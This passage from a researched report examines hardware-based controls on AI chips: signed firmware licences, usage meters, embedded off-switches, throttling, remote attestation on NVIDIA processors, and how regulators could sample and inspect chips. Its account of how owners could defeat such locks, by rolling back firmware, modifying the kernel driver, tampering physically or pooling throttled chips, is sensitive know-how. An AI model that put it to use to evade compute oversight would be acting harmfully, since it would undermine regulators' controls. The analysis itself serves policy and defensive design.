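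The bureau's example would limit the number of chips in a group without slowing the links between them. On the A800, NVIDIA slowed every chip's links by a third, but customers could still connect as many chips as they liked. Limiting the size of the group is closer to what officials were worried about. The example also resembles the encryption rule, because the exemption would depend on how hard the mechanism was to defeat as well as on whether it was permanent.

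The bureau asked for specific proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, with estimates of their cost, time to market and likely demand. It also asked for other hardware-based ideas. Comments were due by 18 December 2023. The request itself exempted no chips, and the bureau did not say how it would judge whether a proposal was hard enough to circumvent. The bureau's own example assumes that a chip can keep a private key secret from an owner who can examine the chip in a laboratory, but the bureau cited no existing product that could do this.

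## Designs for licensing AI chips through firmware

In January 2024, two American research organisations, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, each described offline licensing, which makes an AI chip depend on signed licences. This was the kind of mechanism the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted when it sought comments on technical ways to limit exported chips, with a deadline a month earlier. In a Wired report on the CNAS proposal, Knight (2024) wrote that a government or an international regulator could issue the licences, refresh them periodically, and cut off access to AI training by refusing a new one.

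Both organisations covered several mechanisms but did not work out the engineering of this one. Petrie then did so in detail, looking for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deploy quickly. Petrie's design is a firmware update that could be installed on new chips at the factory and on chips already sold. It would enable or disable the whole chip without examining what the chip was computing.

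### What a licence contains

A licence in Petrie's design is a small file with three pieces of information and a signature.

| Field | Content | What it is there to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Device ID | The identity of one particular chip | One licence running thousands of chips |
| Licence ID | A number that rises with each new licence | The same licence working twice |
| Allowance | The number of clock cycles the chip may run | Indefinite use |
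| Signature | Made with the regulator's private key | Forged or altered licences |

Clock cycles are the regular ticks that time a processor's work. Petrie chose them because every AI chip can count them and the count closely tracks how long the chip has been in use. A chip probably has several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering with one.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other things a chip could meter, including arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, traffic between chips and energy. A narrower meter tracks AI work more closely but can miss the same work done another way. For example, a chip can multiply matrices with its floating-point units or its integer units, so a regulator would have to meter both.

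*Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies offline licensing to AI agents already in use, requires the budget to be in a unit that hardware can count. It suggests arithmetic operations, running time, tokens (the pieces of text a model handles) or calls to outside tools. A chip can count clock cycles itself, but it would probably have to trust software to report tokens and tool calls, because those are software events.

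Petrie's licences have no expiry date, so the chip doesn't need a clock that keeps time while the power is off. But an owner could save up unused licences and keep using the chip for months after the regulator stopped issuing them. To discourage this, the regulator could require, before issuing more licences, a signed report from the chip showing that it had used the earlier ones.

### From start-up to halt

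The licence check begins after secure boot has accepted the chip's firmware.

1. The chip looks for a licence in memory that keeps its contents without power.
2. It checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence ID is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does no computation.
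4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence ID and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
6. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

A chip must accept a new licence only if its ID is larger than the last one the chip used, as Petrie requires. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any ID lower than the last one, which, read literally, would let the last licence be used repeatedly.

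Owners could license their chips without connecting them to the internet. They would collect the device IDs, send them to the regulator by e-mail or through a website, and load the licences that came back. Each chip could store several licences so that it didn't stop working each time one ran out. Petrie would let manufacturers distribute licences from their existing servers but would not let them decide who gets one, because refusing a customer is bad publicity.

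### How long a licence can last

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about 6.6 days at an assumed clock speed of 1.75 GHz. Running the chip at half that speed would make the licence last about 13 days, but the chip would do no more work.

A regulator would prefer short licences, because a chip keeps running on its current licence after the regulator stops issuing new ones. But the memory for recording used licences limits how short they can be. The safest place for that record is a set of fuses, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each licence uses one bit and the chip has to last five years, the average licence can be no shorter than five years divided by the number of spare bits.

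| Spare fuse bits | Days each licence must cover | Allowance at 1.75 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 183 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ cycles |
| 100 | 18 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ cycles |
| 276 | 6.6 | 10¹⁵ cycles |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ cycles |

The example licence has 100 bits and would need to be almost three times as long. A regulator that wanted to stop a chip in an emergency might have to wait 18 days, or longer if the owner had stored spare licences.

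Restarts use up the fuse bits faster. The meter loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off, so every restart requires a new licence and uses another fuse bit. A chip with 100 bits that lost power once a week would use them all in 700 days, however long each licence was, and could not record any more licences after that.

Petrie offers an alternative for chips without enough secure memory. At each start-up, the chip would generate a request containing random data, and the regulator would sign that request. The chip would not need to keep a record of old licences, because an old signature would not match a new request. But the owner could no longer load a month's licences in advance, and each restart would have to wait for the regulator's reply.

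### What the design repairs in the AES-NI switch

Nearly every part of the 2024 design answers a weakness in the switch on the 2011 laptops.

| Weakness of the AES-NI switch | Part of the licensing design meant to cure it |
|---|---|
| Teazle could run an edited BIOS | The chip checks the manufacturer's signature before running firmware |
| Dell customers could go back to an older BIOS | Rollback protection blocks versions below a recorded number |
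| The register accepted a setting without checking who was entitled to it | The regulator signs each licence |
| One BIOS file worked on every laptop of the same model | Each licence names a single chip |
| The register kept no history | Secure memory records which licences the chip has used |
| A setting lasted for as long as the firmware kept writing it | The allowance runs out |

Petrie rates the firmware checks and secure memory as highly important, though a chip that requests a fresh licence at every start could work without the record of old licences. Attestation, duplicate meters and protection against physical tampering get a medium rating.

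The design still shares a weakness with the laptops, where AES-NI worked unless the firmware turned it off. An AI chip under this scheme would also work unless its firmware stopped it, so the lock depends on which firmware can run. One faulty official release, like the NVIDIA driver that omitted the mining limit, could undo the lock.

The manufacturer also has more power than the regulator. The chip checks the regulator's signature with a public key stored in the firmware, and the manufacturer, which signs the firmware, could replace that key in a new version. *Resourced Authority* argues that whoever holds the key for signing licences is the real governing authority, but in Petrie's design the holder of the firmware key can overrule the regulator. Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, which would protect against one regulator's key leaking but not against the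 manufacturer replacing the keys.

The remaining threats come from someone with the chip on a workbench, and they translate into further requirements:

- The signature check has to give the right answer even if someone disturbs the chip's power supply. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that designers commonly repeat important steps and compare the results.
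- The meter needs more than one source, and the chip should discard its remaining allowance if the readings disagree.
- The chip has to compare the meter with the allowance during operations that no program can avoid.

Firmware can meet these requirements only as far as the hardware beneath it allows.

### Whether existing chips have the parts

Petrie's evidence that existing hardware could support licensing comes from NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 AI chip. The brief describes secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. A component called the CEC authenticates the graphics processor's firmware before letting it start. Rollback protection needs a safe place to store its counter, so Petrie concludes that the H100 must also have secure memory.

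That is a sound inference, but licensing needs free space in that memory, and Petrie could not tell how much there was. The brief also seems to describe the CEC as separate from the graphics processor. If the secure memory is in the CEC, the graphics processor would need a protected way to write licence records there.

Later studies add some support. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites RAND's finding that the H100 has keys fused into it at manufacture and can sign reports about its own state. The chip also has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power, which could serve as a meter. Ansari considers the counters the weakest option against a determined owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

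The public evidence is far from complete. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside examination of security in NVIDIA's graphics processors, says that the exact details are unclear because the processor's side of the system is proprietary. It reports that the setting for one protected mode can be stored in a memory chip attached to the processor and takes effect at the next reset. A licence record kept in ordinary rewritable memory like this would be much less secure than one in fuses, because an owner might restore an earlier copy.

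### Estimates and prototypes

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six months, with deployment possible within a year. These were rough guesses, made without access to the chips' internal designs and based mainly on a comparison with NVIDIA's mining limiter, which Petrie thought was probably harder to build.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites Petrie's estimate that firmware licensing needs less than a year of research. It calls the method easy to implement and rates its resistance to tampering as low.

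No working version of Petrie's firmware appears in the later studies. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware-enforced licensing as plausible but lacking a working prototype. Ansari was more optimistic about licensing built on AI chips' existing security features, judging that it would need engineering but no fundamental research. Neither rating shows whether the estimates of three and six months are accurate, since those assumed that a manufacturer would do the work.

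The closest work to a prototype is an off-switch that Forzani, a student, describes in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026). Forzani wrote it in hardware design code and tested it on two small graphics-processor designs. It accepted genuine commands and rejected repeated ones. Checking a command took about 1,376 cycles, less than a microsecond at 1.75 GHz, and the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area.

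Forzani's result shows that the cryptography can be small and fast, which few people doubted. It is much weaker evidence about licensing, because a licensed chip has to stop when no command arrives, and Forzani's switch acts only when it receives one.

### How later designs changed the proposal

Designs published in 2025 kept the signed licence but differed on what should enforce it and what a regulator should ask for in return. O'Gara and colleagues adopted RAND's division of the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttling action, which is what the chip does when its allowance runs out. In their paper, based on an August 2024 workshop, the chip could slow down or lose only one function instead of stopping. The paper does not settle how much work a licence should cover or how to manage licences for hundreds of thousands of chips.

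*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using firmware for more than licensing. A chip could estimate its location from signal delays and shut down outside its permitted country, connect only to chips on an approved list, or need permission to switch between training models and running them. The compute provider would authorise the chips. If that provider has a commercial interest in keeping customers, this brings back the conflict that Petrie wanted to avoid. The paper acknowledges that firmware would not give perfect security, and it proposes keeping export controls as well.

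Petrie and Aarne propose making licence renewal conditional on how the chips have been used. The owner would run software that recorded the chips' activity and show the evidence to auditors, who would then support renewal. This would give a regulator finer control than simply enabling or disabling chips, and the chip would not have to assess its own work. For stronger protection, they propose adding a separate processor to check the chip's compliance, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the chip when tampering occurs.

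New hardware would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to all the leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers start in earnest. Equipment fitted to existing chips would be quicker to deploy but easier to detach.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gave up most of the speed of the firmware design in exchange for security. A firmware lock can fail at a single point, such as the start-up check. The newer design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls something essential, such as the route that data takes, and works as follows:

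1. The block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the power comes on.
2. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature, adds the allowance and counts down as it works.
5. At zero, it stops the part of the chip it controls.

The random number replaces both the licence ID and the fuse record. With 128-bit numbers, the chance that a new one matches an old licence is less than one in a trillion trillion. The owner can't save licences for later, because the block hasn't yet produced the numbers they would have to match. Petrie also describes a version without random numbers. Daily licences over five years would then need about 2,000 one-time bits in each block, twenty times the 100 spare bits assumed earlier for a whole chip.

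This design corrects the weakness that firmware licensing shares with AES-NI. The chip stays off unless the blocks turn it on, so replacing the firmware would not unlock it. The authority's public key is built into the circuit, so the manufacturer can't change it with an update. To run the chip without a license, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them.

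Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100, which has 80 billion. Other requirements would be harder to meet. Chip designers would have to cooperate, and outsiders would have to investigate the finished chip before they could trust it. The chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data to request its licences, which might worry a company that keeps its data centre offline to prevent leaks.

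An honest owner would also depend heavily on the licensing authority. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for repairing a broken connection. But a power cut erases the allowance, so a data centre that lost its electricity and its connection together could not restart until licences arrived by another route. Petrie also calls for backups of the signing keys in several places, because the chips would never work again if someone destroyed every copy.

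Inspectors who can enter a data centre have simpler options than licensing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that they could cut its power or have particular chips unplugged. It also says that emergency shutdown by licence would probably need chips hardened during manufacture. Licensing is therefore most useful for chips that inspectors can't reach, but the owners of those chips can also tamper with them undisturbed.

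### What to restrict, and what more chips can replace

A lock can leave part of a chip running, but the owner can then combine that remaining capacity with other chips. If a restricted chip keeps a fraction *f* of its normal speed, an owner needs at least 1/*f* restricted chips to match one unrestricted chip, even when the work divides perfectly.

| What the lock does | What remains | Chips needed to match one unrestricted chip |
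|---|---|---|
| Stops all computation | Nothing | No number is enough |
| Slows all computation to 1% | 1% of normal speed | 100 |
| Cuts one memory resource to an eighth | About 20% on the worst-affected work | 5, for that work |
| Slows links outside an approved group | Full speed within the group | 1 for small jobs; for large ones it depends on the training method |

The 1% figure comes from RAND's version of offline licensing, as Ansari describes it. A smuggler with 10,000 chips whose licences had expired would have the equivalent of 100 working ones. The remaining 1% lets an honest owner whose licence is late run small jobs, and for most purposes the restriction is nearly as strong as disabling the chips completely.

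*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) instead tests restricting parts of the memory system. In simulations of an NVIDIA A100 running calculations from large language models, cutting one resource to an eighth reduced speed by up to 80%. The throttling circuits would need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, each of which stores one bit.

The effect depended heavily on what the chip was doing. Shrinking a shared cache slowed prompt reading by about 80% but barely affected answer writing. Adding delay to that cache mostly slowed answer writing instead. An owner could therefore use restricted chips for whichever stage still ran well, unless the lock combined several limits. The simulations covered running models, not training them, and Ma and Forzani assumed that nobody could alter the hardware.

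Limits on bandwidth between chips work only while large training runs need fast links, and engineers have been reducing that need. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites DeepMind research that achieved comparable training results with two orders of magnitude less bandwidth between chips. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. He found no analysis of what limit would stop the largest training runs without affecting other scientific computing.

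Even so, link limits remain popular. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements. Five included link limits, four included kill switches and three included licensing through firmware.

Distinguishing between training models and running them poses a different problem, because the chip must detect which it is doing and both consist largely of matrix multiplication. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested them against owners who disguise it.

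If licences only count operations, an owner can also combine the operations they allow across many chips. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second meets the arithmetic threshold in the 2022 export rule. A licence that lasts 6.6 days at full speed would allow it at most 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Reaching that total would take about 58,000 licences, which 10,000 chips could use in about 39 days at full speed. No single licence would look unusual, so a regulator worried about large training runs would have to add up the licences of each owner and of any owners working together.

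An owner might also have chips that never received the licensing firmware. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, so they are not necessarily hidden, but a licensing scheme would be easiest to evade with chips that nobody had counted.

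### Why an owner would install it

The AES-NI owners went to great trouble to get their update because it gave them faster encryption. A licensing update for an AI chip that already runs at full speed offers its owner no comparable benefit, and it adds paperwork and the possibility that the chip will stop working. Owners would have good reason to decline it, and a chip without it might sell for more second-hand.

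Petrie would prefer a law requiring owners to install the update, if governments can pass one. Otherwise, the update could be a condition of keeping the device warranty, or of keeping the "presumption of approval" that makes future export licences easier to get. These incentives should influence a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but they would have little effect on someone with smuggled chips, who probably can't use the warranty and wouldn't apply for a licence.

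Firmware licensing is better suited to new chips. A manufacturer could install the licensing firmware and set the rollback counter at the factory, and governments could then allow sales to customers whom export rules now exclude. These customers would otherwise get no chip, so the restriction comes with something valuable, much as the BIOS update did. Once the chip has arrived, though, the customer gains by removing the lock. If the lock holds, the customer has to keep renewing, because each licence grants only a short allowance and the chip is useless without the next one. A renewal therefore resembles the AES-NI update more than the original restriction does.

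The manufacturer must also be willing, because only it can sign the firmware for its chips. Petrie and Aarne note that other companies make some of an accelerator's components and could modify those, which would partly avoid this dependence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might gain a larger pool of customers, or at least avoid controls spreading to more countries. It could also enforce its own terms of service, for instance against customers who buy cheap gaming cards in bulk to train AI. They warn that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before relaxing existing controls, so a manufacturer could do the work and get nothing in return.

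*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that the main obstacle to governance through hardware is adoption by chip makers, not technical feasibility. It cites the arrangement that let NVIDIA and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. This shows how much market access can be worth to a chip maker, although sharing revenue is very different from building a lock into a chip. Adoption is certainly an obstacle. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* accepts optional features controlled by the user but rejects kill switches. But the lack of prototypes suggests that technical feasibility is not settled either.

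A manufacturer that agreed might still build a weak lock, because its reward is permission to sell the chips and a strong lock costs more. Petrie therefore suggests that manufacturers pay outside researchers for the flaws they find, if the law permits. Petrie also suggests relaxing the export rules on a chip only if researchers find no serious flaws in its lock, which would give the manufacturer a commercial reason to make the lock secure.

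## What owners and regulators would need to verify on AI chips

Running a function on a chip proves that it is enabled, but a failed attempt does not prove that it is permanently disabled. The test program may be faulty, the operating system may be hiding the feature, or the function may need a file that the owner has but did not load. On the 2011 laptops, installing a new BIOS could make all three AES-NI tests go from failing to passing on the same chip.

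A function is permanently disabled only if no firmware, licence or setting the owner could ever obtain will turn it on. Nobody can test every possibility, so a regulator has to reason from what firmware the chip accepts, what that firmware does, and who can sign more of it. One mistake in that reasoning may mean the owner can still unlock the chip.

Owners have the easier job because they mostly need to know that a function is on, and they have no reason to cheat when they test their own purchase. A regulator can't assume that an owner who wants a chip to look restricted will test it honestly, so the owner's benchmark is good evidence of what the chip can do but almost no evidence that a function is disabled.

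Sometimes the owner has the harder task and the regulator the easier one. An owner who worries about a hidden kill switch needs proof that there isn't one, which is as hard as anything a regulator has to verify. Inspectors who cut a chip's power, however, can be nearly certain that it is off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors cut the power wherever monitoring can't give enough assurance, then keep checking that the hardware stays off. This also prevents the chip from doing lawful work.

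### What an owner would check

The buyer of an AI chip with a lock in it would want answers to five questions:

- Does the chip do everything the seller promised?
- Does a firmware update change only what its notes describe?
- Could anyone disable the chip in a way the seller has not disclosed?
- Would lawful work continue if a licence came late or the issuer closed down?
- Who hears an appeal, and how quickly?

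An owner can check without anyone's help whether the chips deliver the promised functions. The owner runs and times each function on every chip, then compares the results with those from a chip known to be good. On an AI chip, this means testing the arithmetic in each number format, the memory and the links to other chips, because a manufacturer can limit each of them separately. Checking the settings menu is not enough, because Dell customers found that theirs showed AES-NI as enabled while the firmware was turning it off. If the chip needs a licence, a short test is not enough either, because the chip could pass a ten-minute run even if it were due to stop working in a week.

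Updates are harder to check because manufacturers can have good reasons to leave changes out of release notes. Kogler and colleagues compared processors' registers across microcode versions and found that some updates had added security registers months before the public learned of the flaws they addressed. Every addition they identified concerned security, and a manufacturer shouldn't reveal a flaw before customers have the fix. Still, owners who installed those updates got changes that nobody had yet documented.

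A careful owner would install an update on a few machines, repeat the timing tests, and keep the old version in case something broke, as it did for Dell's customers. The rollback protection a regulator wants would make the old version unusable. One compromise would be a trial period before the anti-rollback counter goes up, but the owner could also use that period to go back to firmware without the lock.

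No test can rule out an undisclosed disabling function. In August 2025 NVIDIA stated that its graphics processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". That may well be true, but an owner cannot confirm it. A function that responds only to a signed command would not respond to any command a tester could make up. It could also be as small as Forzani's off-switch. Since manuals leave out many registers, an owner would need the manufacturer's design files to know what every part of the chip is for.

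If a licensing scheme existed, an owner could test how long its chips would keep working without new licences by disconnecting some of them from the licence issuer and restarting them a few times. With licences of about 6.6 days, as in Petrie's example, five stored licences would keep a chip running for 33 days if it never restarted. But each restart uses up a licence, so if an electrical fault restarted the chip once a day, the five licences would last only five days.

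If the issuer closed permanently, stored licences would only delay the problem. The owner might ask for escrow, in which a third party holds a permanent licence for each chip and releases it if the issuer disappears. A regulator would probably dislike this, because the third party would hold a permanent unlock for every chip.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes regional attestation authorities, set up under bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN, that would check compliance and handle disputes. Owners could then at least appeal to someone other than the manufacturer's support desk, where Clarkis117 spent about three months getting a BIOS from ASUS. The speed of an appeal matters as much as who decides it, because if a licence lasts a week and a hearing takes a month, the owner loses about three weeks of work even after winning. Temporary licences during the appeal would prevent that loss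 for honest owners, but would also give a smuggler an extra month of use.

### How a chip reports on its own state

Attestation gets around the owner's software by having the chip sign the report itself. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how NVIDIA's H100 does this from patents, presentations, driver code and their own experiments. The exchange goes like this:

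1. The verifier, which is the program that wants the proof, sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip gathers its measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. The H100's report has 64 measurement records.
3. The chip signs a report containing the measurements and the nonce with a private attestation key.
4. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip by following a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
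5. The verifier downloads reference values for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the measurements. If one doesn't match, the chip fails.

The nonce stops an owner from resending an old report. The certificate chain depends on a unique key that NVIDIA burns into fuses on each chip during manufacturing. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate rather than the one from the driver, because someone who had tampered with the driver could substitute a false certificate.

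NVIDIA built this system for customers who rent a chip in a cloud and don't fully trust the company running it. That is closer to a regulator's position than the PC security guidance was, because it treats the person with the machine as a possible attacker. But the system is meant to protect the customer's data, and Gu and colleagues note that it doesn't cover attacks that only stop the machine from working. A pass therefore doesn't assure an owner that the chip will keep running.

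A report also describes the chip's settings only at the moment they were measured. Kogler and colleagues showed that AES-NI could pass a check when a program started and be off later, because the firmware had not locked the setting. A regulator would have to repeat the exchange often, or know that the measured settings can't change between reports.

### What NVIDIA's attestation covers

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service says the measurements cover the hardware configuration, the firmware, the chip's state during start-up and while running, and the microcode that the driver loads. After the comparison, the verifier lists the firmware and driver versions and the chip's unique identifier, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. The list also shows whether secure boot is on, whether debugging features are enabled, and whether the nonce and the measurements match.

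The list has no entry for the rollback counter, for licences used or remaining, or for which of the chip's functions are enabled. Petrie had anticipated this gap and hoped manufacturers could add the counter as another field.

Some of this information may already be in the 64 records. An answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* says that the chip signs measurements of its fuses as well as its firmware, and manufacturers often keep rollback counters in fuses. But the reference files for graphics processors label their entries by number, so an outsider can't tell what each record describes. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* includes a table that names the measurements for its network cards, and a similar table for AI chips would presumably take little new engineering.

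In the forum question, a user reported that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs with full control of the operating system. According to the answer, attestation checks the firmware that the kernel driver loads onto the chip but does not directly check the kernel driver itself. An owner could therefore remove a limit in the kernel driver without changing the attestation result. If a regulator wants to verify a limit remotely, the manufacturer has to put it in something the chip measures.

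NVIDIA accurately describes attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. A regulator needs more than that, because an authentic release can still omit a restriction, as NVIDIA's accidental 2021 release omitted the mining limit.

NVIDIA also handles nearly every step of the process. It makes the chip, signs the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the service that compares the chip with them. Intel has its own attestation service, but it relies on NVIDIA's to check the graphics processor. A regulator could do the comparison independently, but it would still be using values that NVIDIA had chosen. Anyone can list and download those values, according to *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a page from the IETF, the body that writes internet standards.

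Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for data centres, is the nearest thing to routine attestation for a government. NVIDIA says the service checks each chip daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers will use it to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

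The service covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly half a percent of the world total by Epoch AI's count. Its attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The service can also monitor the older H100, but owners have to run attestation for it with NVIDIA's separate tools.

Owners can inspect the program that Fleet Intelligence installs on their machines because NVIDIA publishes its source code. NVIDIA says the program only reads data, but owners may be more concerned about the data that NVIDIA collects. NVIDIA's reference-value service collects IP addresses and each chip's unique identity, so a company that attests its whole fleet gives NVIDIA an inventory of its chips. O'Gara and colleagues list privacy for chip owners among the problems that hardware mechanisms have yet to solve.

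### An innocent mismatch

A chip can fail the comparison even if nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, by blowing fuses that permanently switch off faulty memory channels. The chips then work normally, but their measurements change. NVIDIA warned customers that five versions of its driver didn't recognise the repair as legitimate, so attestation could fail on chips that nobody had tampered with until customers installed a newer driver.

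This would have been much more serious under a licensing scheme that stopped chips automatically after a failed report. If one chip in a thousand had an innocent mismatch, a regulator checking 100,000 chips would see about 100 failures even if nobody had cheated, and would have to investigate them before cutting anyone off. An owner whose chips were stopped over an innocent mismatch would need the appeal to work within days.

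The repair is encouraging for regulators because when NVIDIA blew a fuse, the chip's measurements changed and verifiers detected the change. If a manufacturer disabled a capability by fuse and disclosed which record showed it, the chip could report remotely that the fuse had blown. Since nobody can restore a blown fuse, that report would come closer than any speed test to proving that the capability was permanently disabled. This would still require that the fuse actually controls the capability and can't be bypassed.

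### What a regulator would check

A regulator first needs a list of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include verification mechanisms on the chip. Petrie proposes that the manufacturer keep the public key of every chip it makes, so that a regulator could match each signed report to an entry on the list. A match shows that a chip with that key signed the report, but it can't reveal chips that were never listed.

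The regulator needs to know each chip's firmware version and rollback counter. Suppose version 12 is the first to contain the lock, and a chip reports running it. If the chip's counter is still at 9, the owner can reinstall version 11 after the inspection. Only a counter at 12 rules this out. NVIDIA's results currently include the version but not the counter, so they can show that an owner has installed an update but not that the owner can't reverse it.

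Signing keys are the hardest part for an outsider to check, because a stolen copy leaves no mark on the original. A regulator would want to know where the manufacturer keeps its firmware key, who can use it, and how many people must approve each use. It would also want a log of everything the key has signed, including versions made only for testing. An auditor could compare the log with the firmware found on chips, though the log can't prove that nobody used a stolen key elsewhere.

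The regulator's own licence key needs the same care. Petrie suggests that if several regulators share the signing, signatures from two-thirds of them might be enough. With three regulators and two signatures required, a thief would need two keys, and licences could still be issued if one regulator lost its key or refused to sign. Requiring all three signatures would protect better against theft, but a single lost key would then stop every chip once its stored licences ran out, which is the failure owners fear most.

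Independent reviewers must confirm that the code they read is the code that chips run. They would study the source, compile it themselves, and check that the result is identical to the manufacturer's firmware file. Without the compiling step, they might approve one program while the manufacturer shipped another. They would then check that the published reference values match that file. After that, attestation can show that a particular chip is running the firmware they reviewed.

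Reviewers would have to check each new firmware version, or at least the parts that changed. They could do little of this with public material. Gu and colleagues found that the kernel driver was the only open-source component of NVIDIA's system, and attestation doesn't check that driver. A manufacturer could show reviewers the rest in confidence, but other governments would then have to trust those reviewers. Even a perfect firmware review wouldn't cover the chip's silicon.

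### How many chips to inspect

SecurityWeek reported that research in 2025 showed physical access can undermine attestation on commercial hardware, including NVIDIA's graphics processors. In a bulletin that October, AMD said it planned no mitigation because physical attacks were out of scope for the product. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. That position is defensible for a product sold to cloud customers, but it leaves a large gap for a regulator, because the chip's owner has constant physical access to it.

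Physical inspection is the obvious way to narrow the gap. Ansari argues that governance hardware needs to reveal tampering rather than withstand every attempt at it, and compares this with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. Petrie suggests unannounced visits and tamper-evident packaging for future chips. NVIDIA already visits customers after delivery to confirm that its products are where they should be, which is a different check from inspecting them for tampering.

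Attestation can run on every chip every day. Inspectors who have to open machines can only look at a sample, and small samples miss rare problems. In the Dell case, one of dell3237's sixteen servers had AES-NI off. A random check of three servers would have missed it 81% of the time.

If the owner of a large fleet has altered a share *p* of its chips, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include no altered ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of finding an altered chip, inspectors must therefore check at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) chips.

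| Share of chips altered | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 |

The last row corresponds to 300 altered chips in a fleet of a million. A team that could check 50 chips a day would need up to six working days to find one altered chip if 1% of the fleet were altered, and up to 60 working days if 0.1% were.

These figures assume that the fleet is large compared with the sample. In a data centre of 10,000 chips, inspectors who never check the same chip twice need 294 checks to find at least one of 100 altered chips, and 2,588 to find at least one of ten. The number of checks falls noticeably only when the sample is a sizeable part of the fleet.

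The other assumptions are easier for an owner to break. The inspectors have to choose chips at random from a complete list, and the owner must not be able to swap those chips before they are checked. Chips in a warehouse that isn't on the list can't be sampled, however many chips the inspectors open elsewhere.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects an altered chip. If it does so only half the time, finding one in a fleet with 1% altered takes 598 checks instead of 299. If the alteration leaves no trace visible to inspectors, no number of checks is enough. Nobody has published a detection rate for altered AI chips, so that rate is the least supported number in the calculation.

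A clean sample doesn't rule out tampering. After 299 clean checks, a regulator can be fairly confident that the owner has altered less than 1% of a large fleet, but in a fleet of 100,000 that could still be hundreds of chips. Whether this is acceptable depends on what someone could do with them. A regulator worried about the largest training runs could tolerate far more altered chips than one worried about a small group running a dangerous model.

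### Claims and available evidence

| Claim | Who needs it | Evidence that would support it | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip does what the seller promised | Owner | Timed tests on every chip, compared with a known good one | Yes |
| An update changes only what its notes describe | Owner | Tests before and after; source code that compiles to the same file | Tests only; most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed |
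| Nobody can disable the chip in an undisclosed way | Owner | Independent review of firmware and chip design | No; owners have the manufacturer's word |
| Lawful work continues if a licence is late or the issuer closes | Owner | Rehearsed outages; permanent licences in escrow | No; there is no working scheme to rehearse |
| An owner can appeal before the chip stops | Owner | A written procedure with deadlines and temporary licences | No; only proposals |
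| This is a particular, genuine chip | Both | Attestation with a key fused into the chip | Yes on recent NVIDIA chips, though physical access weakens it |
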